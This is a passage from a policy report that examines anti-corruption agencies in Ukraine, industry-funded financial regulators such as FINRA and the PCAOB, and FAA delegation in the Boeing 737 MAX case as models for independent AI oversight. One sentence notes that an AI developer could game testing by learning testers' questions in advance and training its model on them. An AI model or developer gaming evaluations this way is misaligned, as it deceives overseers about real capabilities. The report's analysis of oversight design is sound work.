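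The rule for ties gives the foreign-proposed members even more power. If the panel splits evenly and can't settle the matter within 24 hours, three votes are enough, as long as at least two come from foreign-proposed members. The three foreign-proposed members can therefore pass a decision opposed by all three members the Cabinet chose freely, while those three can't pass one without foreign-proposed support. The Cabinet still makes the appointment, but it has to choose one of the three finalists.

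In the contest that ended in 2023, 78 people applied and 74 met the formal requirements. Twenty-one passed the tests of legal knowledge, general ability and practical skill and were then interviewed about their integrity and competence, according to LB.ua (2023). The Cabinet chose Semen Kryvonos from the three finalists. Completing the contest was one of Ukraine's commitments to the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, according to OSW (2023), a Polish research institute.

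A similar veto blocked the selection of Viktor Dubovyk as head of ARMA, the Ukrainian agency that manages seized assets. The panel voted for him twice, four to two each time, but too few of the foreign-proposed members agreed. One of them, Rita Simoes, said that integrity means more than the absence of wrongdoing and that she was not confident he would withstand public scrutiny. Transparency International Ukraine's *International experts do not support Dubovyk in the ARMA head competition* adds that his account of where his assets came from was part of the problem.

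However, a veto can't get a good candidate appointed. The panel that chose SAPO's head had four international experts and seven members sent by parliament. In December 2021 Oleksandr Klymenko, a NABU detective who had investigated the president's deputy chief of staff, finished first with 246 points to 229. All the international members voted to confirm the result, but only four of the parliamentary members did, one short of the five required (The Kyiv Independent's *Panel head blocks appointment of anti-graft prosecutor*). Klymenko was not appointed until the following summer. Shabunin (2022), an anti-corruption campaigner, describes the selection as a fight that lasted almost two years. NABU's rule for ties would make that kind of obstruction much harder.

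### Integrity checks and an outside audit

NABU's director serves a single seven-year term. The Cabinet can remove the director early only by a two-thirds vote and only on grounds listed in the law, such as a criminal conviction or acquiring another citizenship. These limits protect the director from dismissal far more strongly than Hong Kong's rules protect its Commissioner.

The checks on staff are intrusive, but most of them concern money. An internal unit vets candidates, tests employees' honesty and compares how they live with the income and assets they declare. If a detective on a modest salary drives a new sports car, the unit can start a disciplinary case. A five-member board considers the case, and two of its members come from a civilian council that residents of Ukraine elect online. The director makes the final decision, which the employee can challenge in court. An unscrupulous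 director could still abuse these checks, because the internal unit answers to the director, but an accused detective at least knows what the accusation is and can respond with evidence such as bank statements.

The law also requires a yearly audit by three experts proposed from abroad. The director can be dismissed if the audit finds both that NABU is inefficient and that the director has neglected the job. Outsiders therefore have a say in both appointing and removing the director.

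The first audit did not appear until May 2025, about ten years after NABU opened. It covered March 2023 to November 2024 and, based on 38 criteria, gave NABU 1.4 points out of 3, or "moderately effective". The auditors thought well of NABU's detection of high-level corruption but criticised its monitoring of priority investigations, and made 26 recommendations. They found no improper conduct by Kryvonos. They also noted that NABU lacked the authority to carry out its own wiretaps, a power the KPK had found very useful. This account comes from Transparency International Ukraine's *First audit of NABU rates its performance as moderately effective*. NABU titled its own announcement *External independent evaluation completed: NABU's effectiveness confirmed*, which is more favourable than the auditors' rating. The law requires the government to publish the auditors' opinion, so readers can check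 NABU's version against it.

### Nine days in July 2025

On 22 July 2025, 263 members of Ukraine's 450-seat parliament voted for a law that made the Prosecutor General the effective head of SAPO, the specialized anti-corruption prosecutor's office, with the power to close cases alone (*Protests Erupt As Ukraine Tightens Control Over Anti-Corruption Agencies*). President Volodymyr Zelensky signed it the same day. Volodymyr Yavorsky, a human rights lawyer quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine* (2025), said investigators would now need written permission from a Prosecutor General "completely politically dependent on the president" to pursue any high-ranking official.

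The law did not change Kryvonos's seven-year term or the selection panel. It could weaken the agency anyway, because even a director who can't be fired poses little threat to anyone if another official can close the director's cases. Rules on appointment and removal protect the director, but an oversight body also needs control over its own investigations, and a legislature can take that away with an ordinary vote.

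In 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) also arrested several NABU employees over alleged links to Russia, in what it described as an effort to counter Russian influence. One of them, the detective Ruslan Mahamedrasulov, had been investigating corruption at Energoatom, the state nuclear power company. A court later released the two detained detectives and closed the case, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's anti-graft agencies probe possible SBU role in high-profile case*. Although a country at war has to look for enemy agents in its police forces, as with Indonesia's civics test, the public can't check an accusation of disloyalty based on secret evidence while it still matters.

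Protests began in the largest cities on the day of the vote, the first such demonstrations since the start of the full-scale war. The European Union warned that Ukraine could lose payments from a loan scheme backed by the interest on frozen Russian assets, and funding from the European Investment Bank was also at risk (OSW (2025)). Zelensky gave way after two days and sent parliament a new bill, which NABU and SAPO had helped to draft. Parliament passed it on 31 July.

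The new law restored the agencies' powers and required employees with access to state secrets to take a polygraph test at least every two years. NABU did not object to it, according to RBC-Ukraine. But the Prosecutor General kept the extra power over ordinary prosecutors that the July law had granted, an outcome that the Agency for Legislative Initiatives' *NABU saved, but prosecution not* criticized. The Prosecutor General can also still appoint ordinary prosecutors without an open competition.

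### The investigations that followed

In November 2026 NABU finished Operation Midas, its investigation of the energy sector. NABU alleges that contractors of Energoatom and other state energy companies had to pay bribes of 10% to 15% of their contracts' value, and that more than $111 million and €12 million in cash passed through the scheme between 2020 and 2025. The suspects include a former deputy prime minister and a former energy minister, and the affair led to the removal of Zelensky's chief of staff. Fakti.bg's *Corruption scandal in Ukraine* reports that all of them deny wrongdoing.

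A second case involved the Prosecutor General's Office, which would have controlled both agencies under the July 2025 law. In September 2026 NABU said it had uncovered a criminal group that protected fraudulent call centres with help from senior staff of the office. Ruslan Kravchenko, the Prosecutor General, resigned on 7 September. A week later he left the country and announced that he had approved charges against Kryvonos. His office then said the charges were "not true" and also "canceled", and parliament dismissed him the next day with no votes against, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian parliament dismisses prosecutor general amid corruption scandal*. Nobody has charged Kravchenko in the case. If the law had survived, the head of the Prosecutor General's Office could have closed the investigation into it.

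The conflict has since become more dangerous. On 4 November NABU searched premises used by SBU officials and reported that a senior officer had threatened to use a firearm to keep its investigators out. Later that month Kryvonos and Klymenko said they faced a coordinated media attack, in which officials under investigation accused them of trying to force Ukraine into a bad peace deal with Russia. Kryvonos called public trust "the only thing that protects us in this country" (The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's anti-graft agencies say they face smear campaign*).

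### Why one attack lasted and the other failed

Kryvonos may give the public too much credit. Indonesian students held huge protests in September 2019, partly against the revised KPK law, but the law stayed in force. We can't know whether protest alone would have been enough in Ukraine, because European governments applied pressure in the same few days.

The EU and its members had a great deal of leverage over Ukraine. They had made about $180 billion in aid available to it since 2022, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Parliament votes on bill restoring NABU, SAPO independence*, and Ukraine wanted to join the EU. No foreign government or lender had comparable leverage over Indonesia.

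The way the attacks unfolded probably mattered too. Ukraine's parliament took away the agencies' independence in one day with a provision that anyone could understand. In Indonesia, about a year and a half passed between the new law and the test, and several more months passed before the dismissals. Each step had an official explanation, and the KPK didn't lose its independence on any single day. By the time the effect of the staffing rule was obvious, reversing it would have meant reinstating dozens of people against their employer's wishes. Ukraine reversed its law before anyone could use it to close many cases or break up the agencies.

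The part of the July 2025 law that survived supports this explanation. Parliament weakened both anti-corruption and ordinary prosecutors in the same vote, but demonstrators and donors concentrated on the anti-corruption prosecutors, and only those prosecutors got their independence back. Outside pressure seems to work when an attack is sudden and easy to describe, but it is much less dependable against a change in the rules on staff contracts. An oversight body for AI developers would also be most exposed to changes in its staff contracts, because few people would protest over its testers' terms of employment.

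### Foreign appointers and democratic accountability

In Ukraine, foreign partners' nominees on the selection panels made it difficult to install a loyalist, and the country risked losing money from foreign governments if it stripped the agencies of their powers. Both safeguards are open to the objection that people whom no Ukrainian elected are deciding how Ukraine enforces its laws.

Some people who make the objection have an obvious interest in it. While NABU was investigating his office, Kravchenko complained of the agencies' "uncontrolled influence" and appealed to state sovereignty (The Insider's *Zelensky urges dismissal of Ukraine's prosecutor general after he leaves country*, 2026). A former SAPO prosecutor has claimed that the EU's demands about the two agencies are really requests from the agencies' own heads (УНН's *Керівники НАБУ та САП через Марту Кос просувають власні інтереси*).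 If so, officials could escape supervision this way, though a donor that wants to protect an agency would naturally ask its head what it needs.

The Agency for Legislative Initiatives, a Ukrainian think tank that supports the involvement of foreign experts, makes a more careful version of this argument. Its study of similar panels that help to choose judges and members of judicial bodies, *Decisions of Selection Commissions with the Participation of International Experts* (2026), found that some panels gave only boilerplate reasons for their decisions and that candidates could not challenge most decisions in court. The courts treat a panel's decision as advice to whoever makes the appointment, even though a candidate the panel rejects has no further chance. The think tank wants fully explained decisions, a right of appeal on procedural grounds and, eventually, a review of the foreign experts'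 casting vote.

These criticisms are fair, but they apply less to NABU's panel, because it must broadcast its sessions and candidates can challenge its procedure in court. NABU also reports to parliament every six months. Ukrainian civil society groups, not foreigners, proposed bodies of national and international experts to check officials' integrity, and Ukrainian politicians backed them, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. Parliament wrote the role of foreign-proposed members into law and could remove it.

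The donors' financial pressure is harder to defend on democratic grounds. An elected parliament passed the July 2025 law by a clear majority, and foreign governments helped to overturn it by threatening to withhold funds that the country needed to survive. In this case the protesters wanted the same thing as the donors, and several of the politicians who stood to gain from the law were close to people under investigation. But the threat would have been just as powerful if the public had disagreed. Donors may also lose interest, or decide that a friendly government matters more than an honest one. The agencies would then lose a powerful backer, as Lithuania's anti-corruption service did when its patron fell.

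On balance, the nominees are easier to justify than the threats, because a veto over appointments only narrows the choice and a panel can explain its decisions in public. Outside appointers would suit an AI oversight body for the same reasons, provided they had no stake in which developer did well. Judging by Ukraine's panels, these appointers should have enough votes to break a deadlock as well as to block a bad candidate, and should have to publish their reasons.

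## Financial oversight bodies paid for by industry: FINRA, the PCAOB and accounting standard-setters

The anti-corruption agencies of Hong Kong, Indonesia and Ukraine are publicly funded, so the politicians they investigate have some say over their budgets. Several financial oversight bodies avoid this by charging industry. The best known is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took it as the model for an AI standards body. Industry funding also endangers independence, but the degree of danger depends largely on whether a firm can stop paying.

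### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a private body, run or funded by an industry, that sets and enforces rules for its members. It answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. Brokers could choose whether to join such a body until Congress made membership compulsory in 1983, and FINRA is now the only association they can join, as Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* explains. A firm that FINRA expels can no longer work as a broker.

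According to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered staff, and had operating revenue of $1.66 billion in 2025. About 60% came from regulatory fees, which depend on factors such as a firm's income, trading volume and number of staff. The rest came from charges for services, such as qualifying exams, and from contracts with exchanges and other regulators. FINRA must file any change in fees with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. Because the fees are compulsory, a firm can't respond to an unwelcome finding by cutting its contribution, as a sponsor of a voluntary AI body could.

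A regulator that keeps its fines may be tempted to impose more of them. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* says that FINRA budgets for no fine revenue, that staff pay doesn't depend on fines, and that the board or its finance committee must separately approve how the money is spent. Permitted uses include examination software and investor education. In 2025 FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines, and its board approved about twice as much, $150 million, in rebates to member firms. Refunding a surplus is reasonable for a non-profit, but a board that includes the people who pay the fees will always feel some pressure to send money back rather than hire more examiners.

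FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations in 2025 and worked on more than 6,500 others prompted by a specific cause, such as a complaint or tip. If examiners find a violation, FINRA's lawyers can bring a case before an in-house panel, which may include people from other firms. The accused can appeal to a second FINRA body, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. FINRA can also bar anyone who refuses to hand over records. By contrast, an AI developer that has volunteered for testing can refuse a request for records and risk little more than bad publicity.

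### Public governors with industry careers

FINRA's board has 22 seats, with 11 for public governors, ten for industry governors and one for the chief executive. In 2017 public governors held a majority, with 13 of 24 seats. Public governors must have no "material business relationship" with a brokerage, but someone who has retired from one can qualify. The current public governors listed by FINRA include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a former chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, as well as several former regulators.

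The public seats on FINRA's board are partly the result of a scandal in the 1990s. Academics studying share prices worked out that Nasdaq dealers were colluding to keep a wide gap between their buying and selling prices. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, and the dealers kept the gap at 25 cents or more by avoiding the odd eighths. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had known the facts for some time and done nothing. After the scandal, it agreed to give people from outside the industry a majority on its board.

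Stoltmann and Edwards argue in *FINRA Governance Review* that the public governors often represent the industry anyway. Their main example is William Heyman, who became FINRA's chairman in 2017. He joined the board of FINRA's predecessor as an industry governor. That predecessor relabelled him "non-industry" in 2005 and "public" in 2006, although he worked for the same insurance company throughout. He also sat on the board of a bank that owned a FINRA member. Stoltmann has an interest in the criticism, because he led an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, but the facts about Heyman's career are easy to check. Nguyen and colleagues call the general problem "composition drift".

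FINRA's board appoints its own public governors from candidates its nominating committee puts forward. When FINRA began in 2007, the Massachusetts securities regulator objected to this and wanted groups representing investors, consumers and retired people to help choose the governors. The SEC could have pressed the point, but a 2012 Government Accountability Office report, cited by Stoltmann and Edwards, found that it had done little or nothing to oversee FINRA's governance. An AI body that picked its own public members could develop the same problem, and outside appointers like those on Ukraine's selection panels would make this less likely.

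### Madoff, Stanford and FINRA's enforcement record

FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage at least every other year for 20 years, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. They never noticed that Madoff was running an enormous Ponzi scheme from the same offices, paying earlier investors with later investors' money.

Bowsher, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program*, blamed FINRA's failure to detect Madoff's fraud partly on its "virtual total reliance" on data from the firms themselves. Madoff kept the fraudulent advisory business on a separate floor, with its own bank accounts, and told FINRA that the firm had no customer accounts. FINRA had no legal authority over investment advice. In 2006 the SEC made Madoff's firm register as an investment adviser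 in a database that FINRA operated, but FINRA's examiners had no direct access to the firm's entries.

FINRA's failure over Allen Stanford is harder to excuse. Stanford's brokerage sold certificates of deposit issued by an offshore bank. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources warned FINRA's predecessor of a possible fraud. One was the SEC, which described the returns as "too good to be true" in a five-page letter. Staff in Dallas cut their investigation short because they doubted that the certificates counted as securities, and the firm received only a $10,000 fine over its advertising. The Dallas staff didn't send the SEC's letter to senior management until December 2008. Customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in October 2004, and about $7.2 billion by the time the SEC closed the scheme in 2009.

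Neither case is good evidence of capture. The SEC, a government agency, also missed Madoff's fraud despite detailed complaints. Narrow legal authority and trust in a firm's own records lower the detection rate, *d*, even when examiners are honest. AI testers would have a similar problem if they saw only the models and logs that a developer chose to show them. Bowsher and the other committee members were public governors of FINRA, and their report criticises it severely, which counts in favour of having such governors.

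The more recent figures look worse. From 2004 to 2008, FINRA and its predecessors expelled 21 firms and barred 433 brokers a year on average. In 2025, FINRA expelled one firm and barred 187 people. The number of member firms fell by about a third between 2008 and 2025, too little to explain the drop in expulsions. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) reports that disciplinary cases fell by 22% in 2025, to 431.

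Brokers may be behaving better, but Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, thinks the fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay one occasionally than spend what it takes to comply (quoted in Kahn 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). Kahn also cites the consultancy SLCG, which looked at FINRA's new power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA gave no firm the label in the first year, although SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG works for lawyers in securities disputes and may have counted generously, but if even one of those firms deserved the label, FINRA should have used it.

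### The Alpine Securities case

Some brokers complain that FINRA has too much power. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, had misused customers' money. The panel permanently barred the firm and ordered it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and stop the misconduct. Alpine appealed within FINRA and also sued. In 2023 FINRA began a fast-track case to expel the firm, alleging more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop the misconduct, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

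Alpine's lawyers argued in court that if FINRA is part of the government, the government should appoint the officers who hear FINRA's cases, and if FINRA is private, Congress has given a private company too much of the government's power.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC reviewed the decision, and FINRA changed its rules to require that review. In 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's whole suit. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes her finding that the president has no constitutional authority over FINRA because it is not part of the government. Howell relied heavily on the SEC's power to change any FINRA rule and review its disciplinary decisions. Alpine plans to appeal. In October 2026 a penalised broker asked the Supreme Court to hear another challenge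 to FINRA's in-house fines (Corso 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

Under Howell's reasoning, FINRA is lawful because the SEC can overrule it. Since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, the president has been able to dismiss the SEC's commissioners at will, so FINRA is less insulated from politics than its private status suggests. Compulsory membership is also a legal weakness. In a related case in March 2026, Judge Murphy of another appeals court questioned whether Congress can make people give up a jury trial to become brokers. A voluntary AI body would be safer from this argument, but only because developers could leave it.

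### The PCAOB's levy and inspections

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts while earning large fees from it. Until then, the accounting profession had largely supervised itself. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets. Like FINRA, it is a private corporation overseen by the SEC, but auditors don't elect any of its board members. Exactly two of the five members must be current or former certified accountants. If one of them is the chair, that person must not have practised in the five years before taking office.

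Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokerages, so the audit firms it inspects aren't the main payers. This matters because experiments have found that inspectors report more honestly when the firm they inspect doesn't choose and pay them. The money also bypasses Congress's annual budget, as CFA Institute's *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025) points out.

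The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least every three years. It publishes the serious faults it finds in particular audits without naming the clients. Its criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, but investors can't see the criticisms when they would be most useful. Firms can't refuse inspection, because they need PCAOB registration to audit listed companies. A voluntary AI body couldn't make a developer choose between fixing problems and having them published, because the developer could refuse to be inspected.

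### The KPMG leak

KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had been doing badly in PCAOB inspections. It hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB, and Sweet told his new supervisors he had taken confidential material with him, according to an SEC order. Cynthia Holder, a former PCAOB inspections leader, also joined KPMG. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB, sent Holder the list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect in 2016. In early 2017, after the PCAOB had passed him over for promotion, Wada leaked the next list and asked Holder to help him get a job at KPMG, according to the Justice Department.

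KPMG's executives used the lists to review and improve the audits chosen for inspection before the inspectors saw them. Inspecting a small sample is informative only if the firm has taken no more care over it than over the rest of its work. An AI developer could cheat in the same way if it learned a tester's questions in advance and trained its model on them.

According to the Justice Department, the scheme came to light after Sweet told a KPMG partner that one of her audits was on the list and the partner told her supervisor. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over the leak and over staff cheating on internal training exams (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). A jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG executive, of wire fraud. Middendorf was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, Wada to nine months, and Holder, who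 pleaded guilty, to eight months. Middendorf appealed, arguing that taking the lists was not wire fraud. In a separate case in 2022, a federal appeals court held that a regulator's confidential plans were not property under the fraud laws, which weakened the basis for the convictions.

### Are officials who leave for industry more lenient?

The statistical evidence for banning oversight staff from joining the firms they inspect is more mixed than the KPMG case suggests. An official who wants a job in industry might go easy on a future employer, but might also be tough in order to show off valuable skills.

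In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by how much money the SEC recovered relative to investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had, if anything, obtained tougher results, although parts of the data showed some signs of leniency.

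Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation*, used a large collection of CVs to trace moves between American banks and their regulators. More regulators left for the private sector in periods of intense enforcement. This fits the idea that banks pay for expertise when enforcement is strict, and fits poorly with the idea that they reward leniency. However, it is weak evidence of how any individual official behaved.

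Patent examiners seem to respond differently. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that US examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and that this lowered patent quality.

Visibility may explain the difference. An SEC lawyer builds a reputation by winning public cases, while few people outside the applicant's firm notice how an examiner handles one patent application. If so, AI testers who put their names to published findings would have a career reason to be strict, while those whose work stayed confidential would have more to gain from being agreeable. A waiting period before joining a developer would then be most useful for staff who do confidential work. However, none of these studies covers a field with so few possible employers that offending even one would seriously hurt a person's job prospects.

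### Attempts to abolish the PCAOB, and a new board

The PCAOB's levy doesn't protect it from a legislature that wants to abolish it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have given the PCAOB's work to the SEC (Journal of Accountancy, *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*). The PCAOB survived because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled in June that the provision didn't belong in a budget bill and so would need 60 votes (Flook, 2025, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*).

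The SEC has ample control over the PCAOB. The law originally let the SEC remove board members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025 at the request of SEC chair Paul Atkins, and in January 2026 the SEC named four new members to the five-seat board. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* also notes deep cuts to the board's pay and describes a shake-up after a change of administration as normal. If so, the members' staggered terms do little to insulate them. *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts* (Ho, 2026) reports that the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of Ernst & Young, one of the largest firms the PCAOB inspects.

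The SEC also approves the PCAOB's budget and levy, so companies that must pay the levy can still lobby the SEC to reduce it. For 2026 the SEC cut the levy by 18.4% to $306 million, according to CFO Dive. The budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million, and the PCAOB expected its staff to fall from 864 to 817, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. The inspections budget fell by $6 million and the enforcement budget by $4 million, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *'A New Day at the PCAOB'*.

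The cuts reduced the chair's salary by 52% and other members' by 42%, which Atkins said was more in keeping with public service. The old salaries were high for public servants, but the PCAOB competes with audit firms for staff. The personnel budget of $272.9 million that Thomson Reuters reports still comes to more than $300,000 per employee. An AI oversight body would have to compete with developers that pay far more than audit firms, and a supervisor could weaken the body by holding down pay.

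### Separating the accounting standard-setter from its funders

Accounting standard-setting has had the same problem for longer. Professional accounting bodies set up the International Accounting Standards Committee in London in 1973. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) describes it as a club for its first quarter-century. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 it was replaced by a new board, whose members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control.

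The foundation still needed contributions, including from large audit firms, but the people who wrote the standards no longer worked for those firms, so an accountant who disliked a rule could no longer take it up with a colleague. The American standard-setter, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, has a similar structure but no longer depends on donations. The law that created the PCAOB also introduced a compulsory levy on listed companies to fund the standard-setter.

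Separation from the industry did not protect the international board from governments. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European politicians demanded that banks be allowed to reclassify some assets to avoid reporting losses on them. The European Union threatened to make the change itself. The board gave way within days, without its usual public consultation.

In 2009 the foundation added a monitoring board of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission. Gadinis describes its only power as a veto over who sits on the standard-setting board, though the monitoring board approves the foundation's trustees, who then appoint the standard-setters. Either way, the public authorities influence who writes the rules but do not write any themselves. A government that wants a particular rule has to argue for it in public or threaten to reject the standards.

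More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use these standards. The board can't punish a company that ignores them, but national regulators can, whereas a voluntary AI body's rules would have no such enforcement. The 2001 reform also depended on outside pressure. The accountants had a good reason to give up control because the SEC could refuse to recognize their standards in the world's largest capital market. AI developers that pay for a standards body will have much less reason to give up control of it unless some government can withhold something they need.

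## Aviation and nuclear safety: regulators that depend on the industry's engineers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, is a government agency funded mainly by taxes on tickets and fuel, so Boeing can't cut its budget or vote for its leaders. But Boeing's engineers know far more about Boeing's aircraft than the FAA's do. An agency that needs a company's knowledge may come to share the company's views, even if nobody takes a bribe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for an aviation-style agency for AI, which would have the same problem.

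### How Boeing's employees certify Boeing's aircraft

Before airlines can fly a new aircraft design, the FAA must issue a type certificate confirming that the design meets the safety rules. The manufacturer also needs a production certificate confirming that it can build the design reliably, and every finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. Federal law lets the FAA delegate much of the checking to qualified people outside the agency, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years.

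Since 2009, the FAA has delegated certification work mainly through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. The FAA authorises a company to act on its behalf, and the company chooses employees to serve as authorised representatives. For each new design, the FAA decides which tasks to delegate, and it is supposed to keep anything novel or critical to safety. At Boeing, ordinary engineers submit tests and analyses to show that the design follows the rules, and on delegated tasks the representatives decide for the FAA whether it does. The FAA then reviews the riskier parts of the representatives' work and issues the certificate.

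The representatives act for the FAA, but Boeing pays and supervises them. An older system also used company employees, but the FAA appointed each of them, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new system, Boeing's managers stood between the representatives and the FAA's experts, partly to reduce the number of questions the experts had to answer. This account comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which cites a former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems. The engineer said representatives under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

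An international review that the FAA commissioned in 2019 found that the agency's Boeing office had 45 staff to oversee about 1,500 representatives. Only 24 of the staff were engineers, six of them senior.

### The 737 MAX's flight-control software

The 737 MAX updated an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it unstable in some situations, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

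Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a full flight simulator. In 2013 a group of its employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and more training. They decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. An authorised representative approved the plan.

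Boeing has replied that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and called it new. That may be true, but the international reviewers found that the FAA had received its information in fragments, which went to separate groups, so it was hard for anyone there to see what the system could do.

The FAA also delegated more of the certification work to Boeing over time, from 28 of 87 tasks at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016. It initially kept the safety documents on MCAS for itself, but later delegated those too. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more power over the aircraft, and did not tell the FAA office that oversaw the company. The FAA staff responsible for pilot training didn't know about the redesign either, and they let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

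Some of Boeing's representatives had information that might have changed the FAA's mind. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Several representatives knew this, but no rule required them to tell the FAA, and they didn't. In 2016 another representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing concluded that repeated activation broke no requirement, and nobody passed the concern on to the FAA.

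The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 more than 20 times before it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a similar failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 and killed 157 more.

### Ignorance and deference

The House committee's Democratic staff blamed "regulatory capture" in their report. The Department of Transportation's inspector general gave a milder account in 2021, finding that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA can't have deliberately overlooked a danger it didn't know about, so ignorance explains much of this failure.

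FAA managers also appear to have deferred to Boeing. They sided with the company against their own technical experts over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the FAA's certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the FAA's safety staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply. One respondent compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Kwak argued that officials defer to people of higher status, and here Boeing's status came from knowing more than the regulator.

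Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA tests even after the crashes. The FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, and the tests used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

The calculation at the start of this report treats the detection rate, *d*, and the chance of capture, *c*, as separate. Delegation makes them hard to separate, because the company employs the people who are supposed to detect the danger. A representative at Boeing could lower *d* just by keeping quiet, even if Boeing had won over no one at the FAA. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

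### The 2020 reform law and the door-plug failure

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, which closes the gap that let Boeing's representatives stay silent. It also gives the FAA a say in who becomes a representative and allows larger penalties for pressuring them.

Two months later Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that both included allegations of such pressure, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. In 2015 it had agreed to pay $12 million over many other failures. Its gross profits from 2010 to 2015 exceeded $80 billion, so neither sum can have been much of a deterrent.

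The representatives are still Boeing employees. Dowling (2021), in *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process*, reported that some had worked on a design for Boeing and then approved it for the FAA. An expert panel that Congress ordered to examine the system held more than 250 interviews at Boeing, according to AirInsight's *FAA Administrator's report on Boeing*. In February 2024 the panel reported that a reorganisation had made retaliation against representatives harder, but that managers could still punish them through their pay or the order of layoffs.

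By then there had been another MAX accident. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The aircraft was about two months old, and investigators found that Boeing's workers had removed four bolts during a repair and never put them back.

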